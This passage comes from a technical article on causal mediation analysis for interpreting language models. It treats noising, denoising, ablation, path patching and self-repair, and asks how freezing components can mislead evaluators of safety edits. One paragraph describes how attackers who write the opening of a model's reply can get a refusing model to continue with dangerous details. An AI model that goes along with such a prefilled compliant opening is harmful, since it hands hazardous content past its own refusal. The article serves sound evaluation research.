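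Pearl's reply does apply to training. Developers could add a training term, like the one CUT uses for ordinary text, to stop one later component from reacting to the edit on hazardous text. If they succeeded without changing anything else, the model would behave like the hybrid, and they could have used the natural direct effect to predict its score before training. This condition is hard to meet because changes to weights often have effects beyond their target.

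Controlled effects are easier to apply to a product, because developers can fix a component's output at one value on every prompt and release the model that way. Natural effects can also guide action. If the total indirect effect shows that a later component restored the answers, developers can edit that component as well. Naimi and colleagues doubt the value of learning about mechanisms when nobody can act on the result, but developers can usually act on a mechanism inside a model whose weights they control.

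### Components that lie on both routes

Epidemiologists face a further problem when the treatment changes something that affects both the mediator and the outcome. Steen and Vansteelandt use JOBS II, a trial that invited 1,249 unemployed people to job-search workshops and gave another 552 a booklet. The workshops may reduce depression by helping people find work, which is the mediator. They may also raise people's confidence, which helps them find work and improves their mood in other ways. If L stands for confidence, then:

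Y(1, M(0)) = Y(1, L(1), M(0, L(0)))

Confidence takes its treated value where it affects mood and its untreated value where it affects employment. Statisticians call a variable that takes different values on different routes a recanting witness. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) credits Avin, Shpitser and Pearl with proving that, in most settings with a recanting witness, researchers cannot determine average natural effects from data. Robins and Richardson give two extra assumptions about L(0) and L(1), the variable's untreated and treated values. Either assumption would solve the problem, but the two lead to different formulas, and researchers cannot tell from the data which is right.

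Recanting witnesses, which are variables that the intervention affects and that in turn affect both the mediator and the outcome, are common in a transformer. Suppose developers edit layer 10 and the mediator is the MLP in layer 20. An attention head in layer 15 responds to the edit, and the residual stream carries its output both to the MLP and directly to the logits. The researcher can still calculate natural effects, because they can record the head's output on the same prompt without the edit, L(0), and with it, L(1). But they must decide whether influence that travels from the edit through the head to the MLP counts as part of the MLP's indirect effect.

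The natural indirect effect includes it. To leave it out, the researcher can use what Steen and Vansteelandt call a path-specific effect:

Y(0, L(0), M(1, L(0))) − Y(0, M(0))

This takes an extra run of the treated model with the head frozen at L(0). The researcher records the MLP's activation in that run and patches it into the original model. Schuler, Coffman and colleagues (2024) say in *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* that either version may be of interest, depending on the scientific question.

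### Sampled text and random seeds

A model usually generates an answer by drawing each token at random according to the probabilities it computes. A seed determines the sequence of random numbers, so the counterpart of an individual patient is a prompt together with a seed.

Suppose the original model complies with a dangerous request 60 per cent of the time and the edited model 40 per cent, and that each complies when a random number between 0 and 1 falls below its probability. If both runs use the same seed, and so the same number, the edit turns compliance into refusal in 20 per cent of cases and never does the opposite. With unrelated seeds, 36 per cent of pairs go from compliance to refusal and 16 per cent from refusal to compliance. The average effect is −20 percentage points either way, but an evaluator who wants to count the individual answers the edit changed has to match the seeds.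 Even then, the count depends on how the software turns random numbers into tokens.

Each token that the model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text is a mediator. If an edit makes replies begin with "I cannot help", much of the later difference between the edited and original models may come from those words. An evaluator can block this route by feeding both models the same text. The remaining difference is a direct effect, which is natural if the text is the original model's own answer and controlled if the evaluator chose the text. If the mediator is an activation late in the answer, the earlier words are a recanting witness. The hybrid then combines the edited model's words with an activation that the original model computed from different words.

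When the mediator is text, attackers can produce the hybrid. Some interfaces let users write the beginning of the model's reply, and anyone who has the weights can do the same. A treated model that refuses in ordinary use may continue with the dangerous details once its reply begins with a compliant opening. In this case the direct effect measures what the intervention does under a realistic attack.

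### Which prompts to average over

Epidemiologists average effects over an existing population, but a test designer chooses which prompts to average over. That choice determines how often the mediator is active in the original model. In Pearl's homework example, the natural direct effect was 32 points because 40 per cent of students did the homework unprompted. If 80 per cent did and the four pass rates stayed the same, the effect would be 0.80 × 50 + 0.20 × 20 = 44 points. So an effect measured on four-choice questions may not hold for requests that users phrase freely, even if the component works the same way on each prompt.

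### Interventional and separable effects

Interventional effects are one alternative that avoids cross-world counterfactuals. They replace each person's own M(0) with a random draw from the population's values of M(0). In the homework example, a random 40 per cent of students would do the homework, and the pass rate would be 56 per cent whether or not the students who work unprompted gain more from it. Didelez, Dawid and Geneletti proposed an early version in *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2006) and called it the natural direct effect. Robins and Richardson object that the name already belonged to a different quantity.

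To estimate an interventional effect in a language model, a researcher would patch in the component's activation from a randomly chosen prompt. This activation would be within the component's usual range but unrelated to the current question. If the component normally supplies the name of a city, it would often supply the wrong one, and the fall in accuracy would reflect this lost information as well as the effect of the edit. If the researcher instead draws only from runs on the same prompt, and the model runs without sampling, every run gives the same activation, M(0), so the interventional and natural effects are equal.

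Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect*, compare the alternatives by the criterion that an indirect effect should be zero if, for every individual, either the treatment does not change the mediator or the mediator does not change the outcome. Natural indirect effects always meet this criterion, but interventional ones may not. Suppose an edit switches a component on for half of the prompts, but the answers to those prompts do not depend on it. On the other half, the model answers correctly only when the component is on, and the edit leaves it off. No prompt has an indirect effect, yet random draws from the treated model's activations would switch the component on for half of the prompts that depend on it, raising overall accuracy by 25 points.

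Interventional effects can still help when there are several mediators. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) applies them to a network in which the input can affect the prediction only through a set of concepts. Under its definitions, the effects add up to the total effect without assuming an order in which the concepts influence each other. Avoiding this assumption matters less in a transformer, where the order of the layers is known.

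To estimate separable effects, researchers divide the treatment into a part that acts only through the mediator and a part that acts only by other routes, then apply one without the other, as in the example of the nicotine-free cigarette. CUT changes three layers, so developers could apply the changes to only one or two of them and test the result. These would be complete models that a company could release, which meets the policy objection. But the parts of an edit rarely separate as neatly as the cigarette's ingredients, because a change in any layer reaches the output both through later components and directly through the residual stream. Chen and Lin show that separable effects equal natural ones if the separation holds for every individual, and that they fail to capture the indirect effect when there is a recanting witness. So in most transformers, testing part of an edit shows what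 that part does, but not how much of the effect passed through a chosen component.

Nabi and Benkeser (2026), in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures*, rewrite natural effects as weighted averages of controlled ones. They imagine a marker, present before treatment, that shows what value each person's mediator would take under one of the treatments. In a vaccine trial, it would identify the people who would catch the infection if unvaccinated. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that such markers exist in most medical settings, but in a language model the recorded activation M(0) serves as one. An evaluator can group the prompts by whether a component was active in the original model, and report the controlled direct effect for each group at the value the component had there. Readers can then reweight the groups to match the prompts they expect in use.

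## Which of these effects do experiments on language models measure?

In most mediation experiments on language models, the treatment is a changed prompt, not a safety intervention, so t is 0 for the original prompt and 1 for the altered one. Researchers often report just an "indirect effect", a name they use for several different quantities. To find out which one they measured, we have to check which run they patched and what they put into it.

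### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) introduced the method to research on language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured how likely the next word was to be "he" or "she". The outcome was the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype divided by the probability of the stereotypical one. The treatment replaced the profession with a word that specifies the gender, here "man".

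In their worked example, the model gave "he" a probability of 3.1 per cent after "nurse" and "she" 22.4 per cent, a ratio of 0.14. After "man", the ratio was 13.1. They measured effects as relative changes:

Total effect = Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1 = 13.1 / 0.14 − 1 ≈ 93

Across prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions, the average total effect was 112 in GPT-2 small and 225 in the largest version. With random weights it was only 0.12, so the model acquires the association in training. For a single neuron or attention head, they computed:

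Natural direct effect = Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

Indirect effect = Y(0, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0)) − 1

The second is the pure natural indirect effect on a relative scale. The model reads "nurse", but one component has the activation it would have had if the model had read "man".

A few components accounted for most of the effect. To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and changed "she" to "he". Patching 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them. In the profession prompts, patching 4 per cent of the neurons was enough to match the effect of patching them all. The neurons with the largest effects were in the word embeddings and the first layer. This partly follows from the design, because replacing the whole embedding of "nurse" is the same as changing the word.

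In GPT-2 small, the neurons' separate effects summed to 4.0, but patching all the neurons at once gave an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another, but part of the gap may come from measuring the outcome as a ratio. Suppose ten neurons each multiply the ratio by 1.6, regardless of the others. Each has an effect of 0.6, so the sum is 6, but patching all ten multiplies the ratio by 1.6¹⁰, or about 110, which is an effect of 109. On a logarithmic scale, the ten effects would add up exactly to the joint effect. Vig and colleagues report that their results held under other measures of bias, so the scale is probably not the whole explanation.

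### An indirect effect that always adds up

For the attention heads, the direct and indirect effects nearly added up to the total effect. Vig and colleagues noted that this requires the interaction to be zero, which is not guaranteed in a transformer.

Ban, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Testing Pre-trained Language Models' Understanding of Distributivity via Causal Mediation Analysis*, avoided the problem by using the total indirect effect. If Mia and Lin laughed, then Mia laughed. But if Mia and Lin pushed a rock, they may only have pushed it together. Ban and colleagues tested whether models register this difference, which linguists call distributivity. The treatment replaced a verb phrase like "laughed" with one like "pushed a rock", and the outcome was the odds that the model would judge that the sentence about Mia alone does not follow. They defined the effects as logarithms:

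Total effect = log [Y(1, M(1)) / Y(0, M(0))]

Natural direct effect = log [Y(1, M(0)) / Y(0, M(0))]

Natural indirect effect = log [Y(1, M(1)) / Y(1, M(0))]

The direct effect and the total indirect effect add up to the total effect even when there is interaction, because the total indirect effect includes the interaction. Ban and colleagues pointed out that the effects in Vig's study are certain to add up only in linear models, because Vig paired the direct effect with the pure indirect effect instead of the total one.

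In one of the larger models, DeBERTa-v2-xlarge, the average total effect was 0.856, so the new verb phrase multiplied the odds by about 2.4. Yet the model still classified the second sentence as following from the first in all 164 ambiguous pairs, so an evaluator who looked only at its answers would have found no effect.

### Noising and denoising

Many later experiments compare a clean prompt, on which the model behaves as expected, with a corrupted prompt, on which it does not. Let t be 0 for the clean prompt and 1 for the corrupted one. Heimersheim and Nanda use the term *noising* for copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, and *denoising* for copying a clean activation into the corrupted run:

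Noising = Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) = pure natural indirect effect

Denoising = Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) = −(total natural indirect effect)

Causal tracing, the experiment in which Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject of a prompt, is a form of denoising. A positive result means restoring a hidden state recovered some of the probability of the right answer. Researchers have since used such results to choose where to edit a model, although where to edit is a separate question.

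Heimersheim and Nanda explain that noising identifies activations that are necessary for the behaviour, and denoising identifies those that are sufficient to restore it. The guide to *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, gives the same advice. The pure indirect effect measured sufficiency in Pearl's homework example, but noising tests necessity because the treatment here does damage. If corrupting one activation is sufficient to destroy the behaviour, the intact activation was necessary for it.

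Vaidyanathan and colleagues ran both experiments on every attention head in GPT-2 small. The model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the right name is "Mary". The corrupted prompts use three different names. The outcome is the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Head 9 in layer 9, which copies the right name to the output, ranked first under denoising, where restoring it raised the outcome by 2.575. It ranked twelfth under noising, where corrupting it lowered the outcome by only 0.294. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call this pattern backup compensation, because the head matters less when the rest of the circuit is working.

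The reverse happened with nine heads that detect the repeated name or pass on information about it. All nine ranked among the top 26 heads under noising, but only one did under denoising. Restoring such a head has little effect if the heads that use its signal are still processing a sentence without a repeated name.

Corrupting a component (noising) tends to miss components that have backups, and restoring one (denoising) tends to miss components that depend on others. If either of two components is enough for a behaviour, corrupting one does little, but restoring one brings the behaviour back. If both are needed, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back.

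The difference between the two results is the interaction. When the outcome varies smoothly, Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that:

Interaction = δ_Mᵀ H δ_B

Here δ_M is how far changing the prompt moves the component's output, and δ_B is how far it moves everything that reaches later layers by other routes. H is a matrix of second derivatives, averaged over the relevant activations, which measures how far the later computation is from linear. The interaction is zero if any of the three is zero, so similar prompts usually produce little interaction.

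When the corrupted prompt swapped the two names, the two rankings of heads had a correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical order. With three different names the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. This helps explain why effects nearly added up when Vig and colleagues changed a single pronoun. But they showed this for only the ten strongest heads. In a gender-bias test based on their work, the correlation across all heads was 0.60.

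The names of the two indirect effects depend on which prompt counts as untreated. Vaidyanathan and colleagues take the corrupted prompt as the baseline, so they call the noising result the natural indirect effect and the denoising result the pure indirect effect. Taking the clean prompt as the baseline would swap the two names for the same runs.

The choice of prompts also determines what information an effect concerns. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) patched activations between arithmetic questions in GPT-J. When the questions had different answers, MLPs around layer 20 had a large indirect effect at the last token. When the questions had the same answer, as with 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, that effect fell sharply, while the most influential attention layers stayed much the same. The MLPs therefore seem to supply the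 answer, while the attention layers seem to carry the numbers the model uses to compute it.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Ablation measures what happens on one prompt when a researcher replaces the component's activation with some value m:

Ablation effect = Y(0, m) − Y(0, M(0))

Zero ablation sets m to zero. Mean ablation sets it to the component's average activation over many prompts, and resample ablation sets it to the component's activation on another prompt. If that prompt is the corrupted partner of the original, then m = M(1), and the experiment is noising. In all other cases, the result is generally not a natural indirect effect, because no change of prompt would have moved the mediator to m.

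Mueller and colleagues regard zero ablation as poorly justified, since zero has no special meaning for most components and may be a value that later layers never normally receive. They prefer the mean, although it may also differ from every activation that a prompt actually produces. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) combines the mean with denoising by placing a head's average activation from clean prompts into a corrupted run. This resembles causal tracing, but the inserted value is an average across prompts rather than the activation from the clean version of the same prompt.

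Ablation also removes information unrelated to the question. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a neuron that detects the word "dog". Ablating it may make "is" less likely than "are" after "The dog", although the neuron has no general role in grammar. "The key" and "The keys" differ only in grammatical number, so patching between them is more precise, but it misses whatever the two prompts share.

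To measure a controlled direct effect, the researcher ablates the component on both prompts and computes Y(1, m) − Y(0, m). Ablating it on only one prompt doesn't measure this effect, because the treatment doesn't change. The result can differ between zero and mean ablation.

Ablating a group of components measures the effect of the whole group, which can be smaller than the effect of one part of it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the activations of the 26 heads in the name-finding circuit with those from the corrupted prompt, and the outcome fell by 4.75. Replacing the activations of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help the model when the circuit works, but push it towards the wrong name when the circuit doesn't.

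### Direct logit attribution and path patching

In direct logit attribution and path patching, the component's output becomes the treatment, and the mediators are the components that come after it. The residual stream is a sum, so a researcher can multiply what one component wrote by the model's final matrix and obtain its direct contribution to every logit. (The model rescales the stream just before this step, and the contributions add up only if the researcher keeps the scale from the original run.) Let t be 0 for the normal run and 1 for a run without the component's output, and let M be all the later components. Then:

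Direct logit attribution = Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, M(0))

A component's direct contribution is the natural direct effect of removing its output, with the sign reversed. Later components are frozen at their normal values, so it leaves out how they would respond to the removal. A head that detects repeated names may therefore have a direct contribution near zero and still be essential, because later heads use its output.

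*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) applies the same calculation to a patch. The researchers subtract a component's output in one run from the final residual stream and add its output from another run. The resulting change in the logits is the natural direct effect of the patch. They then patch the component normally, so that later layers can respond, and subtract the direct effect from the effect of this patch to get the total natural indirect effect through those layers.

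Path patching extends this to a route between two chosen components, a sender and a receiver:

1. Run the clean and corrupted prompts and save the activations.
2. Run the clean prompt with the sender's corrupted activation. Freeze the other components between sender and receiver at their clean values, and save the activation that the receiver now computes.
3. Run the clean prompt once more with that activation in the receiver, and let everything after it recompute.

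Let S(t) be the sender's activation on prompt t and O(t) the activations of the components between. If R(s, o) is the receiver's activation when these are set to s and o, then:

Effect along the path = Y(0, R(S(1), O(0))) − Y(0, R(S(0), O(0)))

This is a path-specific effect. Step 2 isolates the sender's direct effect on the receiver, and step 3 measures how much that effect matters for the output. If the receiver is the final residual stream, no later layers need recomputing, so the result is the sender's direct effect on the logits. A sender with a small effect along one path may still be important, because its information can reach the output by another path.

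### Comparing a model before and after debiasing

Jeoung and Diesner (2022), in *What Changed?*, came closer to judging an intervention. They applied Vig's method to GPT-2 small before and after two attempts to reduce gender bias. One trained the model on text in which the gendered words had been exchanged. The other used heavier dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. They also fine-tuned each version to detect toxic comments. The total effects of changing the profession to a gendered word were:

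| Version | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.865 | 0.122 |
| Exchanged words | 2.046 | 0.116 |
| Heavier dropout | 1.858 | 0.092 |

Debiasing lowered the total effect by 29 and 35 per cent, but fine-tuning the original model for toxicity detection lowered it by 96 per cent. Jeoung and Diesner suggest that fine-tuning may act as further debiasing. It may instead have weakened the model's ability to match pronouns to nouns. A model that no longer connects "woman" with "she" also has a small total effect, and in Vig's similar test GPT-2 with random weights scored 0.12.

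Their other tests of bias also gave conflicting results. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures how often a model finds a stereotypical sentence more likely than its opposite, the original GPT-2 scored 56.9 per cent. The version trained on exchanged words scored 55.0 and the dropout version 57.6, although dropout had produced the larger fall in total effect.

Jeoung and Diesner then compared the neurons' indirect effects in the different versions. The largest effects, and the largest changes, were in the word embeddings and the first layer, and they suggested that the bias may originate there. With Y′ and M′ for the debiased model, and leaving aside the relative scale, the comparison is:

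[Y′(0, M′(1)) − Y′(0, M′(0))] − [Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0))]

Each bracket is the pure indirect effect of changing the prompt within one model. The difference between them shows whether a component passes on less of a gendered word's influence after debiasing, but it doesn't show that debiasing worked by changing that component.

Suppose debiasing alters only the last layer, which now halves the difference between the logits of "he" and "she". A neuron in the first layer that used to change this difference by 2.0 now changes it by 1.0, and a neuron in layer 8 that used to change it by 0.2 now changes it by 0.1. The effect of the first-layer neuron falls more, although neither neuron has changed. Measuring how much of the debiasing passed through a component requires patching between the original and debiased models instead.

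Stolfo and colleagues' comparison before and after fine-tuning has the same limitation. They fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B on arithmetic with three numbers, and it reached about 40 per cent accuracy. MLPs in the middle and later layers then had a strong new indirect effect at the last token. Fine-tuning may have taught these MLPs to calculate or changed the information they receive.

### How researchers choose mediators now

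The survey by Mueller and colleagues (journal version, March 2026) organises interpretability research by the kind of mediator. Its general formula for an indirect effect compares a normal run with one in which the mediator takes a different value of the researcher's choice. The formula therefore covers both noising and ablation, and readers can't tell from the term "indirect effect" which one a researcher used.

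Mueller and colleagues recommend choosing the mediator to suit the study's purpose. Researchers who only want to know where in a model something happens can test whole layers, attention heads or neurons one by one. Layers are few and easy to test, but each carries many kinds of information. Neurons are more specific, though even a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers who want to explain a behaviour but have no theory of it can look for directions in activation space, each a weighted combination of neurons. They often find these with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features. Researchers who have a theory about an intermediate step can search for a group of directions that represents that step, then test the group by patching.

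Learned directions are hard to compare before and after an intervention. Mueller and colleagues warn that researchers may have to repeat the search for a direction after substantial fine-tuning or editing. M(0) and M(1) may then no longer refer to the same quantity, but without a new search, researchers may miss what the treated model uses. A whole layer's activations are less specific but easier to match between the two models.

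In the table, t = 0 is the clean prompt and t = 1 is the corrupted one, except in direct logit attribution, where t = 1 means that the component's output is removed.

| Method | Estimand | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Change the prompt only | Total effect: Y(1, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | The change of prompt alters the output by this much |
| Change the prompt with the component frozen | Natural direct effect: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(0, M(0)) | This much of the change occurs without the component's response |
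| Noising | Pure natural indirect effect: Y(0, M(1)) − Y(0, M(0)) | Corrupting this component alone damages the behaviour by this much |
| Denoising, including causal tracing | Total natural indirect effect, sign reversed: Y(1, M(0)) − Y(1, M(1)) | Restoring this component alone recovers this much of the behaviour |
| Zero or mean ablation on one prompt | The mediator's own effect: Y(0, m) − Y(0, M(0)) | The output changes by this much when m replaces the component's usual activation |
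| The same ablation on both prompts | Controlled direct effect: Y(1, m) − Y(0, m) | The change of prompt has this effect with the component held at m |
| Direct logit attribution | Natural direct effect of removing the component's output, sign reversed: Y(0, M(0)) − Y(1, M(0)) | The component contributes this much to the logits without help from later components |
| Path patching | Path-specific effect: Y(0, R(S(1), O(0))) − Y(0, R(S(0), O(0))) | The sender influences the output by this much through the chosen receiver |
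| Noising before and after training | Difference between two pure natural indirect effects | The component's influence on this task has changed, for whatever reason |

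## How can freezing components mislead an evaluator?

An evaluator who freezes the components that come after an edit measures the edit's direct effect, whereas users of the edited model get the total effect. The direct effect can be larger or smaller than the total, depending on how the frozen components would have responded to the edit. Freezing can also create a combination of activations that neither the original nor the edited model produces.

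### When the frozen components would have compensated

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) disabled parts of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. Three attention heads, the name movers, copy that name to the output. The logit of the right name exceeds that of the wrong one by 2.57 in the intact model and by 2.29 with all three heads disabled. After the name movers were disabled, eight other heads, the backup name movers, raised their direct contribution to this margin from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues froze those eight heads at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. An evaluator who saw only the frozen run would put the damage at about 0.85, three times the loss without freezing.

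Freezing later components at their original values overstates removal whenever those components would have compensated, as in the invented model with a backup route. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured the size of this error in six Pythia models, which share the same training text and differ in size. They disabled enough of the heads that retrieve the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then measured the loss of margin on 2,000 new prompts under three conditions:

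- everything else could respond;
- the heads that usually compensate stayed at their original outputs at the answer position;
- two copy-suppression heads, which normally lower the logit of the name the model is about to predict, also stayed at their original outputs.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Loss, nothing frozen | Loss, backup heads frozen | Loss, backup and suppression heads frozen |
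|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

A negative loss means that the margin rose. In the three smallest models the output lost nothing, yet with both groups of heads frozen the same damage appears to cost between 0.46 and 0.82 logits. (In the 1.4B model, freezing also reduced the contribution removed, to 0.71.)

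Compensation also follows weight changes, which are closer to what an edit does. Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in the 410M model to 4-bit precision, using a deliberately poor rounding scheme. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the margin fell by only 0.54.

### When the effect runs through the frozen component

Freezing can also hide a real effect. Suppose developers train layer 10 of a model to write a signal when a request is dangerous, and an MLP in layer 20, whose weights they did not change, turns this signal into a refusal. The original model complies with 90 per cent of dangerous requests and the edited model with 10 per cent. If an evaluator freezes the layer-20 MLP's outputs at their values from the original model, the edited model complies with 90 per cent again. The direct effect is zero, although the total effect is −80 percentage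 points.

A zero effect measured with components frozen shows that the signal has no route to the output except through those components. The evaluator would be wrong to report that the edit did nothing. Similarly, a treatment that works only with aspirin would have no effect on a patient kept off aspirin.

The effect can also disappear for the opposite reason, when the frozen value already determines the outcome. If an evaluator patches in an activation that contains the answer, the edited model may give that answer no matter how thorough the edit was. Evaluators can guard against both mistakes by measuring the controlled direct effect at several values, as long as the outcome can still change under at least one of them.

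### When the frozen values never occur together

The 2.8B model in the table gives an unexpected result. If Gupta and colleagues had frozen every later component, including the final normalisation, the margin would have fallen by 0.89 logits, the size of the contribution removed. With nothing frozen, it fell by 0.48. With the two groups of heads frozen, it fell by 1.77, which is outside the range between those figures. The unfrozen components and the normalisation must therefore have lowered the margin by another 0.88. They were processing a residual stream in which retrieval had failed but the frozen heads kept the outputs they had when it worked. That mixture doesn't occur in either the intact model or the damaged one.

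Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, warn that an ablation may create internal activations that no input could produce. In one test, they replaced the output of an attention head in the last layer of Pythia-160M with zeros. The correct token's logit sometimes rose, even when the head had been increasing it. No attention head or MLP in this model takes that head's output as input, so only the final normalisation could have caused the rise.

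This kind of error can make an intervention look better or worse than it is, and freezing components one at a time will not necessarily expose it. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that the interactions that affect a patching result involve larger groups of components as well as pairs.

### Ablation with nothing frozen

An evaluator can avoid all of these problems by disabling a component and letting the rest of the model respond. This correctly measures the effect of removing the component, but it tends to understate what the component does in the intact model, because other parts compensate for some of the loss.

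McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer's attention and MLP outputs, they computed the direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred answer by freezing later layers. They then computed the total effect by replacing the output with outputs from 15 other prompts and letting later layers recompute. In most layers the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although it ought to be at least as large, since removing a layer can also break the layers that depend on it.

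McGrath and colleagues found two ways that later layers compensated for an ablation. When they ablated the attention heads in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention heads in layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. The late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the preferred answer, also lowered it less after an ablation.

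To measure the whole response, McGrath and colleagues added up the changes in the later layers:

Compensation = sum over later layers of (direct effect after ablation − direct effect before)

At layer 23, compensation explained 92 per cent of the variance in how later direct effects changed. This measures how consistent the response was across prompts, not how much of the loss it restored. Compensation restored about 70 per cent of the loss in the middle layers, where it was strongest. At layer 23, almost all of the response came from MLPs suppressing the preferred answer less than before, and hardly any came from other attention layers taking over.

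At many middle layers, the direct effect was larger than the total effect. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect, because they act through the layers above them. Freezing everything after an edit would therefore exaggerate the damage at many middle layers and hide nearly all of it at early ones.

### Normalisation, neurons and noise

Rushing and Nanda looked for the same response after ablating single heads, on ordinary text and in several families of models. For each head and token they calculated:

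Self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the total effect of ablation is −0.2 and the natural direct effect is −0.5. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, which is the total natural indirect effect of removing the head, with everything after the head as the mediator.

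Some of it involves no later head or neuron at all. Before the final matrix, the model divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's size. A head that supports the right token usually writes in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains grows:

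Change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so division alone offsets more than half of the expected loss of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They present this as a rough figure because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average.

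Researchers traced another part of the compensation to neurons that subtract what a head adds. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the two together add 0.3. Disabling the head also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the most important of the final MLP layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10 per cent of the head's direct effect in over 40 per cent of cases. But the neurons responsible change from prompt to prompt. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

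The amount of self-repair also varied widely between tokens for the same head, and sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so ablating the head improved the prediction. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that there is a single explanation and that ablation is too coarse to reveal it. An ablation compares only two states, with the component and without it, so it cannot show whether a later component switches on when the signal fails or responds in proportion to the signal all along. Ahmad and colleagues changed the signal in steps to find out.

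Researchers asked four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether simple statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. They measured the margin between the two verdicts, which is the average logit of the words for the right verdict minus that of the words for the wrong one. In each model they found a "core" of one or two neurons that accounts for much of the verdict. Setting the core's activations to their values on the partner statement removed between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent of the margin.

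For any pair of statements, let m be the midpoint of a core neuron's two activations, and let Δ be its activation on the partner minus its activation on the statement itself. A dose λ sets the neuron to:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2) × Δ

At λ = 1, the neuron has its usual activation. At λ = 0, its activation is at the midpoint and does not differ between true and false. At λ = −1, it has the partner's activation.

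Every ordinary ablation is a point on this scale, though not always the one the researcher intended. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 on the true statement and +2 on the false one. Zero ablation, which is meant to remove the neuron's signal, here overshoots a full reversal on the true statement and doubles the signal on the false one.

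Replacing an activation with the average, or mean ablation, is better. If the sample contains equal numbers of true and false statements, the dose is near zero on average. But when a pair's two activations are close together, even a small distance from their midpoint is a large dose. Ahmad and colleagues found doses as large as 5.1 for single pairs. For two of GPT-2 small's name movers, they found that the dose from mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to 1 on 8 per cent of prompt pairs for one head and 40 per cent for the other. Resampling from other statements in the task has a roughly even chance of changing almost nothing, when the donor has the same verdict, or reversing the signal, when the donor has the opposite verdict.

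To measure how a later neuron responds, Ahmad and colleagues nested one intervention inside another:

1. Set the core to dose λ, run the partner statement, and record the later neuron's activation.
2. Set the core to dose λ, run the statement itself, and record the margin.
3. Repeat the second run with the recorded activation in the later neuron, and let everything after it recompute.
4. Subtract the margin in step 3 from the margin in step 2.

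The result, E(λ), is the later neuron's contribution to the right verdict at that dose. This is noising carried out inside a model that the researchers have already altered. A positive value means that the neuron supports the right verdict, and a negative value means that it works against it. Within the range from −1 to 1, they found that contributions roughly follow a straight line:

E(λ) = own + gain × λ

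*Own* is what the neuron contributes when the core carries no signal, and *gain* is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a neuron with positive gain a relay, because it passes on the core's signal. A neuron with negative gain is a counterweight, whose contribution rises as the core's signal weakens.

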